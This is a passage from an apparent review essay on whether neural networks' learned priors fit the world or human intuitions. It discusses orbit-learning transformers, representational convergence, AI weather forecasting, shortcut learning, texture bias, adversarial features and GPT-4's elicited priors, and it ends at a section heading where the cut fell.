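In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first attributed the failure on orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring bins began no more alike than those for distant bins. Even after training, the best linear readout of a position from its code had an R² of only 0.86. A network without an accurate map of positions can't compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

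Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. The predictions improved, but the network still did not learn Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, it learned Kepler's ellipses instead. A linear readout recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the readout recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with about 0.9.

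The equations of motion show why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the position and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line. The network has to supply the third, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force.

This is an important reply to Vafa and colleagues because it shows that an ordinary transformer can come to represent forces, but it has three limitations. The restriction to two positions builds in prior knowledge of Newton's laws. Every sun in the simplified dataset had the same mass, so the force depended only on position. Finally, Liu and colleagues used linear readouts, so they did not show that the network would rely on forces when learning a new task.

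The network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out their noise, but computing a force from only two points can't. A developer who chose the more accurate network would pick the one further from the real mechanism. This does no harm for a single planet, since its orbit really is an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the force law would cope with radically unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

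### Whether different models converge on one reality

Before a network gives an output, it turns the input into lists of numbers called representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, because they are all approaching one statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images, text and brain activity as projections of this common reality. If the hypothesis is true, it supports the view that networks learn to fit the world, since networks with different architectures and data would be converging on the same model of it.

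The evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare how two models arrange all the items. Local measures count how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such measures by chance. Wider networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises global similarity even between unrelated representations. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher even between unrelated representations. Local measures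 have a low chance level that doesn't depend on width. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, it is 10/999, or about 1%.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recomputed the score, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The global convergence largely disappeared. Models still became more similar in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

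That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over layers can by itself remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that global and local measures also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

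Another objection is that training may make models less alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. We would expect the opposite if learning pulled models towards one picture of reality. Chance can inflate CKA, though, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data, and finds that convergence is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

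*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge overwhelming but sees no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The Othello results show why this inference is risky. All five architectures tended to merge different boards that had the same legal moves, so they were similar in a way that did not match the true state of the game. Models could also converge on what people notice and choose to record, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions in the usual training data. Convergence is decent evidence that models find the same statistical structure in familiar data, but it does not show that they have found the mechanism that produced the data.

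### Predicting the results of experiments

Tests based on experimental results avoid the problem of labels that people chose. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract comes in two versions, one with the real finding and one with an altered one. Experts pick the version they think is real, and the version a language model assigns the higher probability counts as its answer.

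The models did better than the experts, and a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still. The models were also more likely to be correct when they were confident. Here the learned prior fits the world better than the experts' expectations do, so tracking reality is different from matching human intuitions in this case.

It is less clear that the models have learned how brains work. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained versions of GPT-2, a small and old language model, on scientific text in reverse order. The version with 124 million parameters matched the experts and the one with 774 million beat them. Models trained on reversed text did slightly better than those trained on normal text, though not significantly. Reversing a text keeps the associations between its words, so this doesn't rule out that the models learned something about the mechanism. But it is hard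 to believe that such a small network contains a good theory of the brain. More likely, the models learn from thousands of papers which findings tend to go with which methods and backgrounds. These patterns allow good prediction under familiar conditions, so a test of whether the models have learned the mechanism would need experiments unlike those already in the literature.

### Forecasting hurricanes

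Storms are a useful test because forecasters can't choose which ones occur. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (*Nature*, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model called WeatherNext Cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and compares the gain to a decade of progress in meteorology. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. Its grid of 28-kilometre squares is much coarser than experts thought necessary for predicting intensity, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why this works.

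Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues independently tested FGN, a related Google DeepMind model, in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the leading European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but it underestimated the strongest winds.

One of their results suggests that the model has learned more than separate trends. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable at each place separately, so it did not directly reward this relationship. A referee in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* (2026) worried that such training might not produce physically correct structure, but later wrote that the responses had mostly settled these concerns. Chalumeau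 and colleagues still warn that reproducing a physical relationship does not show that the model has learned the mechanism behind it.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this warning seriously. Weather networks trained to run backwards predicted the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier weather, and running physical equations in reverse amplifies small errors almost at once. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

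Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small and fast processes. Networks learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems without picking up the errors that the processes amplify. The version of Pangu-Weather, a 2022 model, that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time behaved more like the physical atmosphere but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Its errors could also build up faster simply because it takes more steps. In a toy atmosphere, however, networks trained on only the slow variables mostly kept their unphysical behaviour even at the shortest step. Networks trained on all the variables behaved like the true system and made errors about seven times as large.

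As with the ellipses, the model that predicted more accurately represented the mechanism less faithfully. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite tests in which weather models had learned aspects of atmospheric dynamics, and they don't conclude that such models merely replay patterns. The hurricane forecasts are therefore evidence that the models fit the world and have learned something about how storms behave, but not that they have learned the full physics.

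How far this knowledge extends depends on what is unfamiliar about the new case. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies the record rainfall that hit Dubai in 2024. When such an event is new to one region, weather networks can learn from similar events in other regions. They have more trouble with events more extreme than any in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in April 2026, found that conventional models still forecast record-breaking weather better.

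## Features that predict well but that people do not use

The weather networks that perform poorly on record-breaking storms have learned patterns that hold in ordinary weather. Image and language networks have a similar weakness, which researchers call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not when the network is put to use. Some writers also use the word for features that still predict the label in use but mean nothing to people, which is a different problem.

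Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays. The mark doesn't predict pneumonia at other hospitals, so the network's rule fits neither the world nor people's expectations, which puts it in the last cell of the fourfold table. Suppose another network recognises cats from a pattern of pixels too faint for anyone to see, and that this pattern really does go with cats in every collection of photographs. That rule fits the world but not people's expectations. More varied data would show that the hospital mark is useless, but the pixel pattern would still predict cats correctly.

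### Shortcuts that pass the test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also classify new pictures with the same layout correctly, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position.

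The data did not force the network to use position. A convolutional network could not have taken the same shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. Whether position is the wrong feature depends on the intended rule, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "in the eye of the beholder". If they had wanted the pictures sorted by position, a person who sorted them by shape would have failed.

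The pneumonia example is based on a real case in their review. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Its wrong predictions were errors regardless of what the designers intended, because whether a patient has pneumonia is a matter of fact.

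### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence that networks and people use different features comes from pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these pictures and showed them to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and 17% to 43% for three other networks.

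Texture predicts ImageNet labels well. The researchers also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the shapes mostly intact but made the textures uninformative. After training on these pictures, the patch network scored only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

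After this training, ResNet-50 classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. So the same architecture can learn either rule, and it seems to use texture when texture works. The retrained network was also more accurate on images with noise and most other distortions, though not blur. This is some evidence that texture is a shortcut in the strict sense, since it stops working when images are distorted.

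### Why the easier feature wins

Shape also predicts the labels in ImageNet, so texture's usefulness doesn't explain why networks prefer it to shape. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial data in which they could vary each separately.

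Each example starts with two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it less often, say 85%. The network never sees these numbers directly. It sees a list of 100 inputs,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's set how strongly each feature shows up in the inputs. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but no more informative.

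The two features are correlated, and even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut. With the figures above, it gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the inputs, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, even though it was the less predictive feature. In one example the bias was 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

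Their theory suggests that the shortcut needs far less than a 64-fold advantage. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, and after some approximations, they prove that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's strength in the inputs and μ rises with its predictivity. Since μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, the network would favor the less predictive feature if it were only about 24% stronger in the inputs. The theorem gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size, which could be tiny near that point.

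Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on it too much, even if the circle's colour was the less reliable predictor. They also trained networks to classify birds photographed against land or water. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell on birds with the "wrong" background, and it fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped. Networks may also favour texture over shape because texture covers a large area.

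In real training the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label. But the choice of feature also depends on the network. Teney and colleagues learned activation functions that gave networks a weaker simplicity bias, and they could steer networks towards different features of the same images by changing the activation function. This weakens the claim that network priors fit the world, because how much of an image a feature covers has no general connection with whether it will keep predicting.

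### What newer tests of texture found

Later researchers found problems with the pictures of cats in elephant skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. The jump from 22% to 81% may therefore have come more from the network ignoring background texture than from it getting much better at recognising shapes.

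Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. Agreement between people's answers was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore favor shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues also object to scoring by ratio, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the original pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

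Burgert and colleagues avoid the conflict by removing one kind of information from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. Smoothing removes fine texture. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as ears or wheels. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and four networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

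| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape shuffled | Local shape shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. They estimate the damage from how much closer together the categories move on a fixed set of simple image measurements. When they compared blurring with warping at equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that these networks do rely more on texture.

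This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because changes that damage those simple measurements equally may not equally damage what a network or a person uses. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with smooth warping, which could explain part of the disagreement. They limit their conclusion to the operations, models and data they tested.

The dispute over which feature CNNs rely on most matters less for agreement with people. In the table, ResNet-50 with basic training is more fragile than people whichever kind of information is missing, while CLIP is close to people in every column. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when a picture's texture and shape conflict, and that adding language to their training moves them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based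 AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops. Captions reflect how people categorize what they see, so it makes sense that learning from them makes a network's choices more human.

Making a network more human-like does not always make it more accurate. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied much more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. From above, a field and a residential area differ more in texture than in outline, so a human-like preference for shape could make a network less accurate on such pictures.

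### Equal scores from different rules

Even networks with the same architecture and training examples can learn different rules. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper. They trained image classifiers that were identical except for the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on corrupted ones.

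Thomas McCoy and colleagues had already found an extreme case in language. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will classify it as an implication. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

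All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model, so they had essentially the same learned prior. That prior must have been compatible with several rules, and chance events in fine-tuning determined which one each copy learned. A measurement on one trained network therefore shows only one of the possible outcomes, which complicates any claim about what a network's prior favours. A developer who trains a single network on examples of good conduct has the same problem, because a high score on similar examples would not show which rule the network had learned.

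BERT also used cruder shortcuts. In a dataset of arguments described in the 2020 review, it could pick the correct line of argument more often than chance by looking for the word "not". A language model that had seemed to reason about these arguments did no better than chance when researchers removed such superficial cues.

More pretraining can help a model prefer grammatical features to surface ones. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who ran the RoBERTa experiment described earlier, also found that a little pretraining was enough for the model to represent grammatical features, such as the form of the main verb. But only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words regularly chose them over surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the".

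This fits with the idea of availability, since pretraining seems to have made the grammatical features easier to use. The language models in these experiments are old and very small by current standards. If the trend continued, today's models should prefer grammatical rules more strongly, but we still wouldn't know which rule they prefer in matters where people's writing is less consistent than it is in grammar.

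### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a network get it wrong. In a famous case, a network identified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people could not see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes often contain real information about the class, although many researchers took the errors to be a kind of malfunction.

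They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0,

where δ is a change too small to matter to people. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. A cat's ears would normally be a robust feature, because an invisible change can't remove them.

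To find out whether networks really learn from non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a new class for each picture, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network classifies the picture as the new class.
4. Label the picture with the new class.
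5. Train a fresh network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, unchanged ones.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats. In one version, the researchers chose the new classes at random, so people could hardly predict a picture's label from what they saw in it. In a harsher version, they used a fixed rule, for example relabelling every dog as a cat and every cat as a bird. The table gives the fresh network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures with their usual labels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

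| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible dog would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost every test picture wrong. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The network's 43.7% accuracy therefore means that it learned the invisible patterns despite misleading visible features, and that these patterns also occur in unaltered pictures.

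Different architectures learn similar patterns that people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the changes had also added faint traces of features that people do use. In the version with random labels, Goh attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to these traces. That explains part of the result, but most of it still holds. The objection is weaker for the version with a fixed rule, because there the visible features of the original object push the network towards wrong answers.

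Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) points out that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust feature that predicts the label with a fragile one that doesn't. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but answer that networks trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary pictures.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one classifier. They don't fool other networks, and a new network can't learn the classes by training on them. This is consistent with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which was only that useful non-robust features exist and that networks use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both explanations. It again finds that networks can learn non-robust features when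 the robust ones point to the wrong class, and it treats "adversarial bugs" as a separate category.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raises a more fundamental objection. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that all had wrong labels, and it also did well on the ordinary test. On this view, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another model's errors. A model that mistakes a dog for a cat has probably responded to something catlike in the picture, which people might also be able to see. Good performance after training on wrong labels is therefore not enough to prove that the useful features are invisible to people. That conclusion also depends on how small the changes to the pictures were in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, thanked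 the critics for experiments that had refined their understanding of the phenomenon.

The experiment is also limited because its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures. It shows that non-robust features predict the labels in CIFAR-10, but not that they would do so in photographs taken with other cameras or chosen by other people. The hospital token would have passed such a test too. Geirhos and colleagues count adversarial examples as partly a result of shortcut learning, while Ilyas and colleagues present the patterns behind them as genuine features of the data. Both descriptions can be right, because a pattern may predict well in untouched photographs and fail when someone deliberately alters them.

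Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from people. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a feature people recognize, such as "a tail", has no special status. They describe training a network to resist adversarial changes as a way of imposing a prior on it, and they expect robust and understandable networks to need human priors built into their training. If they are right, predicting the same data better will not make a network's features match people's.

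### Whether people meet the same standard

Critics often cite shortcuts and adversarial examples as proof that networks don't really learn. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner replies that such critics compare networks with an idealised picture of human thought, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". In studies of animals, it has led researchers to test children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind a plastic screen, and then treat the difference in results as a difference in ability.

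Buckner thinks it would be fair to count an infant's single encounter with a toy as tens of thousands of training examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with the toy provides at least 6,000 views, and the brain also replays experiences during sleep. An infant who learns about a toy from one encounter may therefore not be using less data than a network that needs thousands of pictures.

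Adversarial examples may also be less foreign to human perception than they look. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless pictures that networks confidently classify as ordinary objects, and people were good at guessing which label the network had picked from a list. Networks normally have to choose from a list, whereas people can say that a picture looks a bit like a guitar without being one. Giving people the same restriction makes the comparison fairer, but people who can guess a network's label don't necessarily agree with it, and the labels would still be wrong by people's standards.

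The newer work on texture supports Buckner's general complaint. Clickable outlines and unrecognisable textures may have exaggerated the human preference for shape. The 2020 review describes rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint, and students who pass exams by memorising. Learners of all kinds take shortcuts, so finding one in a network does not show that the network can't learn, though the shortcut is still no safer to rely on.

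Buckner suggests that networks may be right to use features that people can't see, and that people may ignore these features only because human perception is not sharp enough. He gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than specialists did. It would be odd to reject its predictions just because no person could have made them.

On this defense, a network's priors can fit the world without matching human intuitions. That works for proteins because their shapes don't depend on anyone's opinion. It is harder to apply to another of Hermann and colleagues' tests, in which networks learned to label photographs of faces as attractive. As smiling became a better predictor of the label in training, the networks relied on it more than its predictive value justified. If someone says that smiling is not what they meant by "attractive", no measurement of the face can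 show that the network was right.

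## Measuring whether networks and people draw the same conclusions

When a label records an opinion, the only way to check a network is to compare it with people. Networks and people can agree on familiar cases but generalize differently to new ones, so researchers have tried to measure what each expects before seeing much evidence and what each learns from a few examples.

### Chains of answers

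Psychologists often measure the human prior with a procedure called iterated learning, in which the experimenter uses each answer to generate the data for the next question. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In their lifespan task, they told the model a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. If the model said 80, a program picked a random age between 1 and 80 and asked the same question about a man of that age.

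Suppose a learner thinks that men die at either 60 or 90, with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and that a chance meeting could come at any age he lives through with the same probability. If the last answer was 60, the next man is under 60, so both lifespans are still possible. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of 60 against 90 are

(1/4 × 1/60) : (3/4 × 1/90) = 1 : 2,

and the learner answers 60 with probability 1/3. If the last answer was 90, the next man is over 60 a third of the time, which rules out the shorter life. The learner then answers 60 with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Repeating these steps gives the following chances of the answer 60:

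| Starting answer | After one step | After two steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 25.9% | 25% |
| 90 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 25% |

Wherever the chain starts, it converges to the learner's prior. Let h be a hypothesis (here a lifespan) and d the data (an age). The chain alternates between drawing d from p(d | h) and drawing h from p(h | d), a procedure statisticians call Gibbs sampling. If h already follows the prior p(h), the pair follows the joint distribution p(h)p(d | h), and drawing a new h from p(h | d) doesn't change that distribution.

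The argument assumes the learner gives each answer with a probability equal to its confidence in that answer. If the learner always gave its best guess, the chain could end somewhere else.

### What GPT-4's chains settled on

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They did not retrain GPT-4, so the chains should show the prior it had already learned. They chose tasks that psychologists had already given to people.

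One task concerned causes. GPT-4 saw how often a gene was switched on in 16 DNA fragments without a certain protein and in 16 fragments with it. It then estimated two strengths, w₀ for background causes and w₁ for the protein. If the protein can only switch the gene on, the gene stays off only when both causes fail, so the chance that it is on in a fragment with the protein is

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁).

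The next step drew new data from these estimates. The chains settled after seven steps, or eight in a version where the protein switches the gene off.

To test whether GPT-4 really uses the prior they had inferred, Zhu and Griffiths asked it for new causal judgments and tried to predict them from that prior and two others. The uniform prior treats all pairs of causal strengths as equally likely. The "sparse and strong" prior, which psychologists proposed for people, favours a single powerful cause.

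| Predicting GPT-4's judgments | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein switches gene on: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Protein switches gene on: typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Protein switches gene off: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Protein switches gene off: typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The prior from the chains did best on three of the four measures, though its lead over the uniform prior was small when the protein switches the gene on. These scores compare GPT-4 with itself, so they don't show that it agrees with people. To compare it with people, Zhu and Griffiths had only the graphs in earlier papers, which they compared by eye. The causal priors looked similar, including in four variants with different cover stories, but the size of the remaining differences can't be measured this way.

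The other tasks involved coin flips and six everyday quantities. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Over the 12 steps, its answers moved towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails, as people's answers did in a similar experiment. For the everyday quantities, such as lifespans and the baking times of cakes, the most common values in GPT-4's chains matched those in people's chains.

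### Chains that end in a false prior

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation for the coin result, which oddly seems to mean that GPT-4's prior treats most coins as completely biased. Suppose a model just repeats the proportion it has seen, so after 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The program then flips a coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times and might get 8 heads, so the model's next answer is 80. The proportion keeps changing at random until all ten flips come out the same, after which it can't change. Every chain therefore ends at all heads or all tails, even if the model has no prior that favors biased coins.

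Changing the starting value distinguishes the two cases. If the chains sample from a real prior, they converge to the same distribution wherever they start. If the model just repeats proportions, the share of chains that end at all heads equals the proportion of heads at the start, so 30% of chains that begin with 3 heads in 10 would end there.

Cui and Yu ran this test on six models. GPT-4o mini followed the repeating pattern closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave the same result from every start, a hump around one half, which is a more sensible belief about coins. GPT-4o almost always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and its chains could get stuck only at the other end.

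The original GPT-4 was not among the six, so its result may still reflect a real prior. But the coin task is now weak evidence that GPT-4 and people share a prior. A person who repeated the observed proportion would produce the same two peaks, so the similarity could come from a shared way of answering rather than a shared belief.

The lifespan task gave much better results. A model that gave the answer best supported by the data alone would say that each man is about to die, because a man of 40 is most likely to turn up in a sample if men live to exactly 40. None of the models did this, and their chains ended in similar distributions from every starting value. This doesn't prove that the models were sampling from a prior, because a model that always answered 78 would also end in the same place from every start. From its chain, we could infer roughly where its prior is centred but not how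 wide it is.

### People, GPT-4 and the true frequencies

Lifespans and cake recipes have true distributions, so we can check people's priors against the world as well. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, gave 350 undergraduates questions like the one about the man's age and compared their median answers with the best predictions from public records.

The best prediction depends on the shape of the distribution. Men's lifespans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a good guess for a man of 18 or 39. Many films earn little and a few earn a huge amount, so the best guess for a film's total earnings is about one and a half times what it has earned so far. People adjusted their predictions to these shapes. Their answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions for lifespans, film earnings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the terms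 of US representatives, and close to the best predictions for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve.

People did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. Reigns roughly follow a distribution p(T) ∝ T·exp(−T/β), where T is the length of the reign and β sets the scale. If a pharaoh has ruled for t years, the best guess for the total is

t + β ln 2.

The records give β ≈ 9.34, which makes a typical reign about 16 years. A separate group of students estimated 30 years, which corresponds to β ≈ 17.9. For a pharaoh in his eleventh year, the true distribution gives a total reign of about 17.5 years, and the students' prior gives about 23.4. People's prior had the right shape but too large a scale, perhaps because they were thinking of modern monarchs and didn't allow enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

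In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (2008), Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that these accurate predictions are averages over many people. A crowd's average can be accurate even if each member remembers only a few examples. If that is what happened here, a network that matches the human prior may be matching an average that describes few individuals.

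We can learn little from GPT-4's match with people on most everyday quantities. All six quantities in this comparison were also in the 2006 experiment, and people were close to the truth on five of them. A model that had learned only the true frequencies would have matched people on those five without sharing any of their intuitions.

People's judgments clearly differ from reality only on the length of pharaohs' reigns, and there GPT-4 was closer to reality. Zhu and Griffiths report that its distribution differed from people's and gave more appropriate predictions. This is a single question, again judged by eye. A plausible reason is that GPT-4's training text included histories and lists of kings, which record how long pharaohs actually ruled.

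### Learning a rule from photographs

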